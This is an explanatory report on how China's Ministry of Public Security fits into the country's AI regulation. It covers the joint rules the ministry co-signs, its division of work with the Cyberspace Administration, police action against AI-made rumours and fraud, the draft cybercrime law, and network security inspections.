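# The Ministry of Public Security in China's system of AI regulation

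## Which agency does what in Chinese AI regulation

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is China's national police ministry. Chinese legal texts use "public security organs" for the ministry and the provincial, city and county police under it. These forces investigate crime, keep public order and supervise the security of computer networks. Since 2021 the MPS has also co-signed a series of rules on artificial intelligence, including rules on chatbots and video feeds. Several agencies share the regulation of AI, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has done most of the drafting of these rules. How far the MPS's signature shows that Beijing treats AI as a security matter first depends on what the police do within this system.

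China has no general AI law. It regulates AI mainly through departmental rules, which are binding and issued by one or more ministries or agencies. They rank below the laws of the national legislature and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey for companies by the law firm Han Kun, describes how regulators have issued such rules, and lesser "normative documents", for one application of AI after another. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law provide the legal framework for both. The MPS already holds powers under higher laws, so when it signs a departmental rule, the rule mostly settles where those powers apply to AI.

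### The agencies

After the US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, described the Chinese agencies involved in AI in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's primary internet and data regulator and the lead author and enforcer of its binding AI rules. The CAC is as much a party body as a state one, because it serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

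The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. It appears in those rules as the "telecommunications" authority. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. According to Sheehan, the leadership assigned it to coordinate AI policy among the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this. He could not establish how the coordination works or how well.

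The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early AI plans and ethics principles. Since a 2023 reorganisation it has served as the office of a party commission on science, and it now plays only an indirect role in domestic AI rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer protection.

English-language accounts sometimes confuse the MPS with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), an intelligence service. Sheehan mentions that the MSS is involved in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities, but it has signed none of the joint rules discussed here.

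### Two phrases that divide the work

The basic division of labour dates from the end of 2021, when four agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what users see online. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation of the rules published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In this translation, Article 3 makes the CAC responsible for "overall coordination" of governance and supervision nationwide, while the telecommunications, public security and market-regulation departments supervise "on the basis of their respective duties". The article repeats the arrangement for local government, so a provincial police department has roughly the same relationship to the provincial cyberspace office as the MPS has to the CAC.

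"Overall coordination" means that the CAC plans and arranges the work of the whole group. The CAC also conducts assessments and imposes penalties under the same rules. The phrase "on the basis of their respective duties" refers to other law rather than listing AI tasks for the police. To learn what the police may do to a recommendation service, a company therefore has to look up their general powers, mainly under the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on crime and public order.

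The regulation does not specify which department acts first when their responsibilities overlap, or whether one department's decision prevents the others from acting. It is also unclear whether the CAC, as coordinator, could overrule the police. Suppose a video platform has no working anti-fraud system, and its algorithm pushes investment scams to retired users. The CAC has an interest because the scams are online content, the police because fraud is a crime, and SAMR because consumers are losing money. The platform has breached Article 7, which requires anti-fraud systems, and Article 31 allows any of these departments to issue a warning.

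Later rules vary the formula. In AGORA's translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 3 keeps it but names only the telecommunications and police departments beside the CAC. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also in AGORA, name no coordinator. Article 16 lists eight kinds of department, with the CAC first and the police sixth, and has each act according to its duties. The NDRC's unannounced coordinating role dates from about the same time, but neither the text nor Sheehan links it to the omission. The coordination clause came back in 2026, with the CAC as coordinator and the NDRC among the agencies that act within their own duties.

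### Who signed which rule

The table lists six joint texts. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) lists the issuing bodies of the first two. The entry for the 2023 measures uses AGORA's copy, which ends with the names of seven agencies. The fourth entry follows the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The entries for the two 2026 texts draw on a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and the promulgation order in Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

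| Subject | Issuing agencies | Date | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT, MPS | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | CAC, NDRC, Ministry of Education, Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, MPS, National Radio and Television Administration | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
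| Labelling of AI-generated content | CAC, MIIT, MPS, National Radio and Television Administration | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| AI that simulates human personalities | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Network data security risk assessment | CAC, MIIT, MPS | Adopted 1 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 |

The MPS and MIIT both signed all six documents, including the April 2026 measures on companion chatbots and similar services, which five agencies issued as a numbered order. Other agencies signed depending on the subject. The broadcasting regulator joined for generated content and labels, and SAMR joined for services that sell to consumers. The MPS is therefore a standing member of the group, but its signature alone is weak evidence that it has special weight, because MIIT's record is identical.

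An agency can also have duties under rules it did not sign. Article 4 of the April 2026 measures gives supervisory work to the press and publication department, which was not a signatory. The labelling measures differ from the rest in form because the four agencies issued them through a notice to their local offices, including the provincial public security departments, rather than as a numbered order. The data rule covers network data generally and applies to AI companies because they handle data.

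### A framework without the police

On 8 May 2026, four weeks after the measures on human-like AI, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued major guidelines on AI agents without the MPS, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. The guidelines' full title is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents.

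The document's purpose partly explains who signed it. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), a translation of the official explanation, a CAC official presents the document as a step in carrying out the State Council's "AI+" initiative, which aims for agents and other new smart products to exceed 70 per cent adoption by 2027. Much of the text, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), concerns technical standards, toolchains and sectors where agents should spread.

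The opinions still cover police matters, calling for measures to stop people using agents for automated attacks, online fraud and other crimes. In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities "together with relevant regulators" are to decide where agents may operate and to apply filing, testing and recall requirements. The MPS could easily be one of those regulators.

The MPS did not sign the agents document, which shows that the government can set the direction for a new class of AI without the police as a signatory. This is probably because the document is mainly about industrial development, which is the business of the three agencies that signed it. The document's lack of penalties is a less likely explanation, because the MPS was one of nine signatories to general guidance on algorithm governance from September 2021, which set no detailed rules of its own and is listed in Sheehan's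 2023 inventory.

### What changed when the police signed

The CAC first published the algorithm rules as its own draft on 27 August 2021. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) translates that version. Four agencies signed the final version four months later, so the CAC's draft can be compared with the jointly issued text.

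Graham Webster of DigiChina listed the main differences between the draft and final rules at the top of the translation by Toner and colleagues. The first was "more bureaucracies at the table", as MIIT, the MPS and SAMR had joined the CAC in administering the rules, though the CAC kept its coordinating role. The final version also requires a licence for algorithmic services that carry online news, and bans algorithmically generated fake news. It drops the draft's explicit ban on discriminatory or biased user tags. It adds protections for elderly users, including against fraud, and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Webster thought this last ban probably reflected SAMR's role.

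Setting the articles side by side shows what the police gained.

| Matter | CAC draft, August 2021 | Four-agency version, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| General supervision | CAC alone, including enforcement (Art. 3) | CAC coordinates; MIIT, police and SAMR supervise within their duties (Art. 3) |
| Grading of providers | CAC (Art. 19) | CAC with the other three (Art. 23) |
| Security assessment | CAC with unnamed "relevant" departments (Art. 24) | CAC with the other three, now named (Art. 28) |
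| Warnings and fines | CAC (Art. 27) | Any of the four (Art. 31) |
| Interpretation of the rules | No provision | All four together (Art. 34) |
| Algorithm registry | CAC (Arts. 20–21, 29) | CAC (Arts. 24–25, 33) |
| Public-order penalties and prosecution | Under existing law (Art. 27) | Under existing law (Art. 31) |

The final version gave the police a named part in assessing algorithms, a right to technical and data support from companies during inspections, the power to issue warnings and fines under the rules, and a role in interpreting them. Their heaviest powers did not depend on these changes, because the CAC's solo draft already provided for punishment of public-order violations and prosecution of crimes. That draft would also have required companies to keep logs for at least six months and hand them to law-enforcement departments that lawfully requested them. The final version replaces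 this requirement with a general duty to keep network records according to law.

It is harder to tell whether the MPS shaped the substance. The final Article 7 adds defences against telecommunications and online fraud to the systems that every provider must maintain, and the new article on the elderly also covers fraud. Because the police handle fraud, Webster's reasoning about SAMR and the competition clause could also apply to the MPS. But the CAC may equally have added the language itself, and no public record of the negotiation shows who did.

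### The algorithm registry

Most AI companies first encounter the regulatory system through the algorithm registry, an online database run by the CAC. The police gained no power over it. The registry covers algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they can sway opinion or bring people together to act. Under the 2021 rules, a provider must file within ten working days of starting its service. It reports its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it proposes to make public. If the filing is complete, the national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to register the algorithm, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its site or app.

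According to Sheehan, companies also disclose which datasets they trained an algorithm on, and some have had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm in it needs its own. He reports that CAC officials in early meetings showed little understanding of the technical details, and that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain them. He still considers the registry a lasting asset for regulators because each new rule can reuse it, as the deep synthesis and generative AI rules did.

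The April 2026 measures build on it again. Under Article 26 in City-Yuwa's translation, the cyberspace offices review the filings every year. Providers of human-like AI send their safety assessments to the provincial cyberspace office, which shares them with other departments. The police are among the agencies that may impose penalties and may summon a company's head after a safety incident. A company can thus enter the market, file its algorithm and submit its assessment while dealing only with the CAC.

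### The hub and its co-signatories

Sheehan's 2023 paper attributes this pattern to the CAC's role as a hub. In his account, the CAC puts its chosen issues before the party's Central Committee and, after getting approval, writes the draft, often with help from experts at think tanks under other ministries. It brings those ministries in as co-signatories when the text is finalized. This creates "bureaucratic buy-in" among fiercely competitive ministries and gives the rule more agencies to enforce it.

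The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has continued to act first on AI rules, with other agencies joining or consenting. It issued the April 2023 draft on generative AI by itself, and six other agencies joined for the final version in July. It also issued the 2025 draft on human-like AI alone (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*), and four agencies joined it in April 2026. According to the promulgation order for the algorithm rules, the CAC's own executive meeting adopted them in November 2021, and the other three agencies "agreed". The order for the 2026 data rule uses the same formula for the MPS and MIIT, which consented to a text that the CAC had adopted.

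Enforcement seems to fit the MPS better than Sheehan's other reason does, because the ministry commands police down to the county level. Sheehan himself does not separate the two reasons by ministry. In 2023 he doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content into areas such as autonomous vehicles or finance.

Three years later, he still describes the CAC as "the regulator" on his map, but now adds that it is interested in psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. He places the CAC and the NDRC slightly above the ministries on his chart. He includes the MPS in a closing list of "other relevant orgs" and notes that it "focuses on the law enforcement side of regulation". The list also includes the foreign and commerce ministries and the Ministry of State Security.

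This placing calls for some caution because Sheehan drew the map to help American officials choose counterparts for a dialogue, and a domestic police force would rank low for that purpose however much it mattered at home. He also warns that turf wars inside the bureaucracy are "really hard to understand from the outside" and that parts of his account are informed speculation. He gives the MPS a single clause, which cannot show how hard the ministry bargains over a draft before it signs. Still, the map agrees with the legal texts, which is some reason to trust it on this point.

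### A national AI law

An AI statute could replace the phrase about respective duties with a firmer division of powers. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one, and its 2024 plan was to submit a draft to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The State Council did not publish the text.

Two groups of Chinese scholars published their own proposals, which have no official standing. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, opens with a statement of purpose that puts innovation and a healthy AI industry ahead of national security and the public interest. The other proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Model Law 2.0 of April 2024, would require a licence for activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for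 everything else. The authority granting those licences could refuse an activity in advance, which is a stronger power than the current registry gives the CAC.

No official draft of an AI law is public yet, although officials have repeatedly promised to work on one. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, head of the legislature's standing committee, promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). On 31 July the NDRC said it would speed up the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no unified national law on AI. Two days later the standing committee ratified an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. Xinhua's *China passes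 law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures it adopted.

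## How police punish crimes and offences involving AI

Chinese police punish the misuse of AI under general laws on crime and public order, because the joint AI rules create no crimes. These are departmental rules, and only a law passed by the national legislature can create a crime or allow detention. The AI rules set duties for companies, with modest penalties for breaching them, and leave more serious conduct to the general laws.

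### Three levels of sanction

Article 31 of the 2021 algorithm rules, in DigiChina's translation of the final version, sets out three levels of sanction for providers that breach duties such as running anti-fraud systems and labelling synthetic content. Any penalty in a higher law applies first. If there is none, the CAC, MIIT, the police or SAMR can issue a warning or a public criticism and set a deadline for correcting the problem. If the provider refuses to correct it, or the circumstances are grave, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $14,500). The article refers public-order violations and crimes to the laws that already cover them.

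| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalty | CAC, MIIT, SAMR or the police | Warning, order to correct, suspension of updates, fine |
| Public-order punishment | The police | Warning, fine or short detention without trial |
| Criminal penalty | A court, after a police investigation and a prosecutor's charge | Imprisonment and other sentences under the Criminal Law |

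Public-order punishment covers many kinds of acts in China because the thresholds for criminal prosecution are relatively high, Nie (2026) explains in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Many acts that Western courts would try as misdemeanours, or even as lesser felonies, go to the police as administrative violations. The police both investigate and decide these cases, whereas prosecutors and judges determine the outcome of criminal cases.

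Spreading false information can be punished under the public-order law or the Criminal Law. A notice from the MPS's cybersecurity bureau, republished in Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026), quotes both provisions. Under Article 29 of the public-order law, police can detain a person for five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency. They can add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, and minor cases bring a shorter detention or only a fine. Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law covers people who invent such an emergency and spread it online, or who knowingly spread one that someone else invented. The penalty is up to three years in prison if the false report seriously disrupts social order, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

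Neither provision mentions AI. Whether an offender gets ten days in detention or several years in prison depends largely on how serious the disruption was, and the police are the first to judge that. For other misuse of AI, they can use the ordinary crime of fraud and Articles 285 to 287 of the Criminal Law, which cover hacking, damage to computer systems and the use of networks for crime.

### A face-swap scam

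Suppose a scammer copies a woman's face and voice from her public videos. He uses a face-swap tool from an online seller to make a clip in which she begs for money after an accident. He posts the clip on a video platform without labelling it as AI-generated. He then phones her father over a line registered to a stranger and sends him the link. The father transfers 80,000 yuan.

Under Article 9 of the algorithm rules, a platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content must label it before it spreads further. Under Article 31, the CAC can warn or fine a platform that fails to do this. The platform must also remove unlawful content, keep records and report it to the CAC and other departments. Other laws, to which Article 32 refers, set the penalties for neglecting this duty.

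A 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires phone carriers to verify their customers' identities and watch for abnormal use of phone cards. If a carrier fails to do this, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications, can order it to correct the failure and can fine it.

Only the police can detain the scammer, investigate him and send the case to prosecutors as fraud. If the father had lost a trivial sum, the police could have closed the case themselves with a few days' detention under the public-order law. The tool supplier's criminal liability depends on what he knew. The Criminal Law punishes people who knowingly give technical support to online crime, if the circumstances are serious. A developer who sold a general video editor and knew nothing of the scam would not have committed this crime.

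Article 31 allows the police to warn or fine the platform as well, but neither the CAC nor MIIT can detain the scammer or the supplier.

### Figures and cases

Police investigated more than 170 cases of AI-generated online rumours in the first half of 2026 and "dealt with" more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). Jiang Guoli, head of the MPS's Criminal Investigation Bureau, gave these figures at a press conference on 24 July and said police were also pursuing groups that supply technical support for AI-related crime.

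"Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to a prosecution, and the published figures do not separate people whom the police detained for a few days from people whom prosecutors charged. The figures include no convictions, and without data from an earlier period they cannot show whether enforcement is rising. They also cover only rumours, so they would not include the face-swap scam or the fraud, forged identities, hacking and data theft that Jiang also listed among the crimes that involve AI.

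China Daily's *Efforts ramped up against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) reports that authorities inspected AI application services more than 600 times between January and June and took over 30 enforcement actions, including warnings, orders to correct and closures of services. The article attributes the inspections to "authorities" in general, so the police may have carried out only some of them.

Much of the police work against AI fraud is preventive. Jiang described risk models that flag frequent video calls from unknown accounts, calls that silently record a voice, repeated attempts to capture someone's face and video requests from overseas. Local police receive the leads and try to reach potential victims before they transfer money. The national anti-fraud app also lets users upload a suspicious video, recording or image to check it for signs of AI.

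Police have acted against people for misusing AI since at least 2023, when officers in the north-western province of Gansu detained a man over a false story about a train crash that he had written with ChatGPT. On 24 November 2026, the MPS's cybersecurity bureau published ten more recent cases. In three of them, police had taken "criminal coercive measures", a term for pre-trial steps such as detention, arrest and bail. In the other seven, they had imposed administrative punishments. The notice gives no detention lengths or fine amounts.

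Two of the three criminal cases concern invented disasters. A man surnamed Ma generated a video of the glass bridge at the Zhangjiajie canyon collapsing as crowds fled, and a user surnamed Wu generated one of a night market in Guangzhou under deep floodwater. A user surnamed Cao received only an administrative punishment for a false report that norovirus had closed schools in four provinces, even though the Criminal Law provision covers epidemics as well as disasters. The notice does not explain the difference, but reach may be part of the reason. The bureau described the bridge and flood videos as drawing wide attention and the norovirus story as causing panic locally.

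In the third criminal case, a user surnamed Han made pictures and videos of himself in police uniform in front of police vehicles. These images contain no report of a danger, epidemic or disaster, so the police may have relied on a different offence, which the notice does not name.

The administrative cases range from inventing an exam candidate whose paper had supposedly been swapped to using a public figure's likeness without permission to sell goods on a livestream. The bureau says the people in nine of the ten cases wanted followers, traffic or sales, and in the tenth a fan was venting anger about a performer. The bureau picked these cases for publicity, so they are not evidence of how often the police use the same provisions against political speech.

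### The draft cybercrime law

The MPS wants broader powers than these laws give it. On 31 January 2026 it published a 68-article draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026). Article 4 would put the MPS in charge of preventing cybercrime, while the CAC, the telecommunications authority and others would act within their own duties and cooperate closely with the police. This would reverse the arrangement in the algorithm rules, where the CAC coordinates and the police act within their duties. If enacted, the draft would be a national law and so would also rank above all the joint AI rules.

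Several clauses deal with AI directly. Article 40(10) would require providers of generative AI to detect, prevent and block the use of their services to create or spread rumours and other unlawful information, or to insult and defame people. Article 41 would require online services and smart-device makers to look for unlabelled AI-generated content and either remove or label it. Under Article 42, network operators would have to assess the risk of crime before launching new technology. AI providers would also have to watch for users who commit offences or mass-produce malicious code, keep records and report them to the police and other authorities.

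Article 40(10) of the bill only requires providers to detect and block AI-generated "rumours". The duty to report them comes from Article 42 and from Article 35, which requires all network operators to report leads on online offences to the police. Human Rights Watch's *China*, a statement calling on governments to press Beijing to drop the bill, places the reporting duty in Article 40(10) instead. The result is similar in practice, because deliberately spreading a rumour is already an offence.

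The draft treats companies and individuals differently. Under Article 60, a provider that neglects its duties would face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) in serious cases. The authorities could also close its service or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers up to 200,000 yuan. The maximum fine would be 50 times the maximum in the algorithm rules. Article 60 does not provide for detention, although Nie lists it among the articles that do.

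The draft's articles on people and organisations that commit or assist offences allow detention of up to 15 days. One of these offences, in Article 28, is publishing false information that disrupts "network order". Someone who posted an AI-made rumour and earned nothing from it could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, compared with 1,000 yuan under the current public-order law. The current law also applies only to people who spread rumours deliberately, a condition Article 28 omits. Public-order punishment and prosecution also remain available, but the draft does not explain when the police should prefer them.

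In the face-swap example, the police could tell the carrier directly to cut off the scammer's line. They could also detain the tool's supplier for knowingly helping him, even if the help was too minor for a criminal case. They could do the same to someone who knowingly rented him computing power, a kind of help that Article 19 specifically forbids.

### The dispute over the draft

In the explanation published with the draft, the MPS argues for prevention. It describes supply chains in which separate groups provide criminals with accounts, technical support, customers and payment services. The ministry argues that punishing individual cases afterwards cannot contain them, and that police often lack a clear legal basis for acting against the suppliers. It wants service providers to be the "first line of defence", with duties that depend on their size and technical ability. Caixin's *China proposes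 new law to dismantle cybercrime supply chains* (2026) also presents attacking these support industries as the bill's main aim. Police researchers in Beijing had already called for stronger law on AI crime in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which found gaps in both the existing legislation and the technical defences.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the bill addresses real problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse material, and that many of its restrictions already exist in Chinese law. It objects that terms like "disrupting online order" and "disseminating false information" are vague enough to cover legitimate speech. It also argues that making providers monitor their users constantly amounts to censorship before publication, citing a 2018 report by the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Article 51 would also require companies to give the police technical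 interfaces and help with decryption.

Nie is more concerned with how the police would use the penalties. He expects companies to censor more than the law requires because they fear fines, and he warns that local governments short of money could treat fines as income. Chinese law allows people to challenge a police punishment in court, so Nie goes too far when he writes that administrative detention has no judicial review. However, a short detention may end before a judge hears the case.

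China Law Translate, a website that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, has examined the concerns about surveillance, censorship and reach beyond China's borders. NPC Observer recommends this analysis on its page tracking the bill, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

The ministry's case is strongest for suppliers, whose help may be too minor or indirect for a criminal charge. It is weaker for rumours, which the police already punish under two laws. For these, the draft mainly raises the penalties and drops the explicit requirement of intent, so the critics have good reason to worry about speech.

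Some critics also object that the MPS is writing a law that it will enforce itself. Nie considers this criticism valid but notes that Chinese ministries routinely draft the laws on subjects they are responsible for. The legislature's plan assigned this bill to the State Council, which passed the work to the MPS. The CAC similarly published a draft law in its own field, on online abuse, on 29 July 2026, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment*. The MPS's authorship is therefore weak evidence of unusual police influence. The two drafts overlap, however, because the MPS's draft would already let both the police and the CAC issue protection orders for victims of online abuse.

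The cybercrime bill has moved slowly. It has been on the legislative agenda since 2021, as the law firm CMS notes in *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, and NPC Observer records it as only a backup item in every annual plan from 2021 to 2025. Public comment closed on 2 March 2026, and in July Jiang said the MPS was still advancing the legislation. On 31 October, *People's Daily* listed the bills for the legislature's next session in *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), and the cybercrime bill was not among them. Nie expects it to pass by late 2027, before the current legislature's term ends, though he thinks economic agencies that want foreign investment may soften some details.

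## How police supervise the security of AI companies' networks

The police can inspect an AI company without suspecting a crime, and they do not need the stalled cybercrime bill to do so. Their authority comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, which deals chiefly with network security, meaning the protection of systems and data against intrusion, damage and leaks. The CAC leads on content security, which means controlling what AI systems generate and spread, especially political content.

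A chatbot needs network security to protect its users' conversations and content security to keep it from producing banned text, and having one does not guarantee the other. The two overlap when an intruder breaks in and switches off the chatbot's filter, because the company then has both a network breach and a content problem. The company's logs are useful for both kinds of security, since they can help trace either an intruder or a user who posted something illegal.

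### The Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Amended Article 9, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), divides the work the same way the algorithm rules do, with the CAC as coordinator. This arrangement was already in the original 2016 law, and the AI rules later copied it. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC's party office and a commission of the legislature, but not the MPS, as the principal drafters.

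The law gives some powers specifically to the police. Under Article 30, network operators must give the police technical support when they investigate crimes or protect national security. Under Article 66, the police can detain hackers whose conduct does not amount to a crime for up to 15 days. They also punish people who steal or sell personal information.

Under the law, the "relevant main oversight departments" penalize companies that neglect their own security, but the law does not say which departments these are. The Beijing police count themselves among them, since their published penalty standards cover operators that neglect network security duties. Those standards still list the old fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a company that refuses to correct a fault or causes harm. The amended Article 61 raises this fine to 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. For a large data leak with severe consequences,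 a company can now be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000), and the responsible managers up to 200,000 yuan each.

The new Article 20 is the law's only article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building training data resources and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and "security supervision". It also supports the use of AI to defend networks. The article names no agency, sets no duty for companies and carries no penalty, so it gives the police no new power. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), by Jin Xin, quotes the law professor Zhao Peng, who sees the amendment as an attempt to balance development and security.

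### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) is the police-run system that grades networks from one to five and sets security duties for each grade. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law applies it to all network operators, including any company that offers a chatbot online. The scheme reaches well beyond the internet industry. The MPS addressed its *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), which DigiChina published in translation, to every central ministry and centrally owned enterprise.

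The grade depends on the harm that a successful attack could do, as a translator's note in the CSET edition explains.

| Grade | Possible harm from a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals and organisations only |
| 2 | Severe harm to individuals and organisations, or a threat to social order and the public interest |
| 3 | A severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a threat to national security |
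| 4 | An exceptionally severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a severe threat to national security |
| 5 | An exceptionally severe threat to national security |

A company that runs a chatbot first decides which systems it has to grade. These would normally include the user database and the servers that pass questions to the model and return its answers. The company then proposes a grade, which might be two for a shop's customer-service bot. A general chatbot with tens of millions of users would more plausibly be grade three, because a leak of their conversations could cause large-scale disorder. The scheme does not give a model a higher grade simply for being more capable.

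A company whose system is grade two or higher files the grade with the police at city level or above. Under measures from 2007, it has 30 days to do this after the system starts operating. The police then have ten working days to issue a certificate or ask for corrections.

Next, a licensed testing organisation tests the system against the national standard for its grade. Grade-three systems undergo this test every year. The company corrects any faults found and carries out its own checks between tests.

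Article 23 also requires the company to put someone in charge of network security, defend its systems against viruses and intrusion, and classify, back up and encrypt its data where appropriate. It must keep network logs, which record how the network ran and any security incidents, for at least six months. The article does not specify whether these logs include users' conversations with a chatbot.

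### The new inspection rules

The police have inspected companies under the Measures for Public Security Organs to Supervise and Inspect Cyberspace Security, or Decree 176, since 1 October 2026. The decree replaced Decree 151, which DigiChina translated in *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). The MPS issued Decree 176 alone, unlike the AI rules it co-signs. *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security* (Mok, 2026) dates its promulgation to 6 August.

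In its note on the draft, the MPS says the main reason for replacing Decree 151 is that it predates China's laws on data security and personal information. The ministry set up a drafting team in May 2023 and consulted police forces across the country and more than twenty other ministries. Public consultation closed on 28 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security closes consultation on draft Measures*.

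The table compares the old decree with the draft, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, and the final version. The last column relies on the MPS's 7 August announcement, which Xinhua republished, and, for algorithms, on MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026).

| Matter | Decree 151 (2018) | Draft (2025) | Decree 176 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be inspected | Internet service providers and organisations that use networks | Also data processors, personal information processors and suppliers | Network operators, data processors, personal information processors and others |
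| Algorithms | Not mentioned | One of eleven points | Covered explicitly |
| Remote testing for weaknesses | No minimum level of police force | Intrusive tests by city-level police or above | Intrusive tests by city-level police or above |
| Other regulators | Police tell them of serious risks | Police coordinate, with joint inspections where appropriate | Police tell them before on-site inspections and inspect jointly where possible |

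The clearest change between the draft and the final version is that the police must now inform the CAC and the relevant industry regulator before an on-site inspection. Under the draft, they had to avoid repeat inspections but could decide when a joint one was appropriate. The MPS also places the coordination of inspections under the national mechanisms for network and data security, which fits the CAC's coordinating role in the Cybersecurity Law.

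The MPS presents these changes as reducing the burden on companies. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* found a similar pattern in the data rules that the CAC, MIIT and MPS issued in June. The regulators eased the draft's demands on business in almost every contested area, but strengthened the framework for supervision in the final text.

### What the police check

Article 7 of the draft lists eleven points for inspection. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) also counts eleven in Article 7 of the final decree. In the draft, the police check whether a company has:

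1. registered its internet connection and reported basic user information;
2. set up security management systems and procedures;
3. kept user registration details and logs;
4. met its MLPS duties on grading, filing, testing, correction and self-checks;
5. protected any critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm the country;
6. installed defences against viruses, attacks and intrusion;
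7. repaired vulnerabilities;
8. taken precautions against prohibited information in public services;
9. carried out its responsibility for algorithm security;
10. protected data and personal information;
11. given the police technical support for national security, counter-terrorism and criminal investigations.

The eighth point is about content. The draft defines "cyberspace security" as network, information and data security together, so an inspection could extend to what a chatbot tells its users. It would also let the police test remotely how well a company screens information, provided they announce the time and scope in advance. For a chatbot, they could send forbidden questions to see whether the filter catches them. The police would therefore have a role in content security, even though the CAC leads on it.

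Under the ninth point, inspectors check whether the company has management systems and technical safeguards for "algorithmic recommendation". In the 2021 algorithm rules, this term includes algorithms that generate text and images. The rules require providers to have systems for reviewing what users publish, protecting data, preventing fraud and responding to incidents. An inspector can check for these systems without examining the model.

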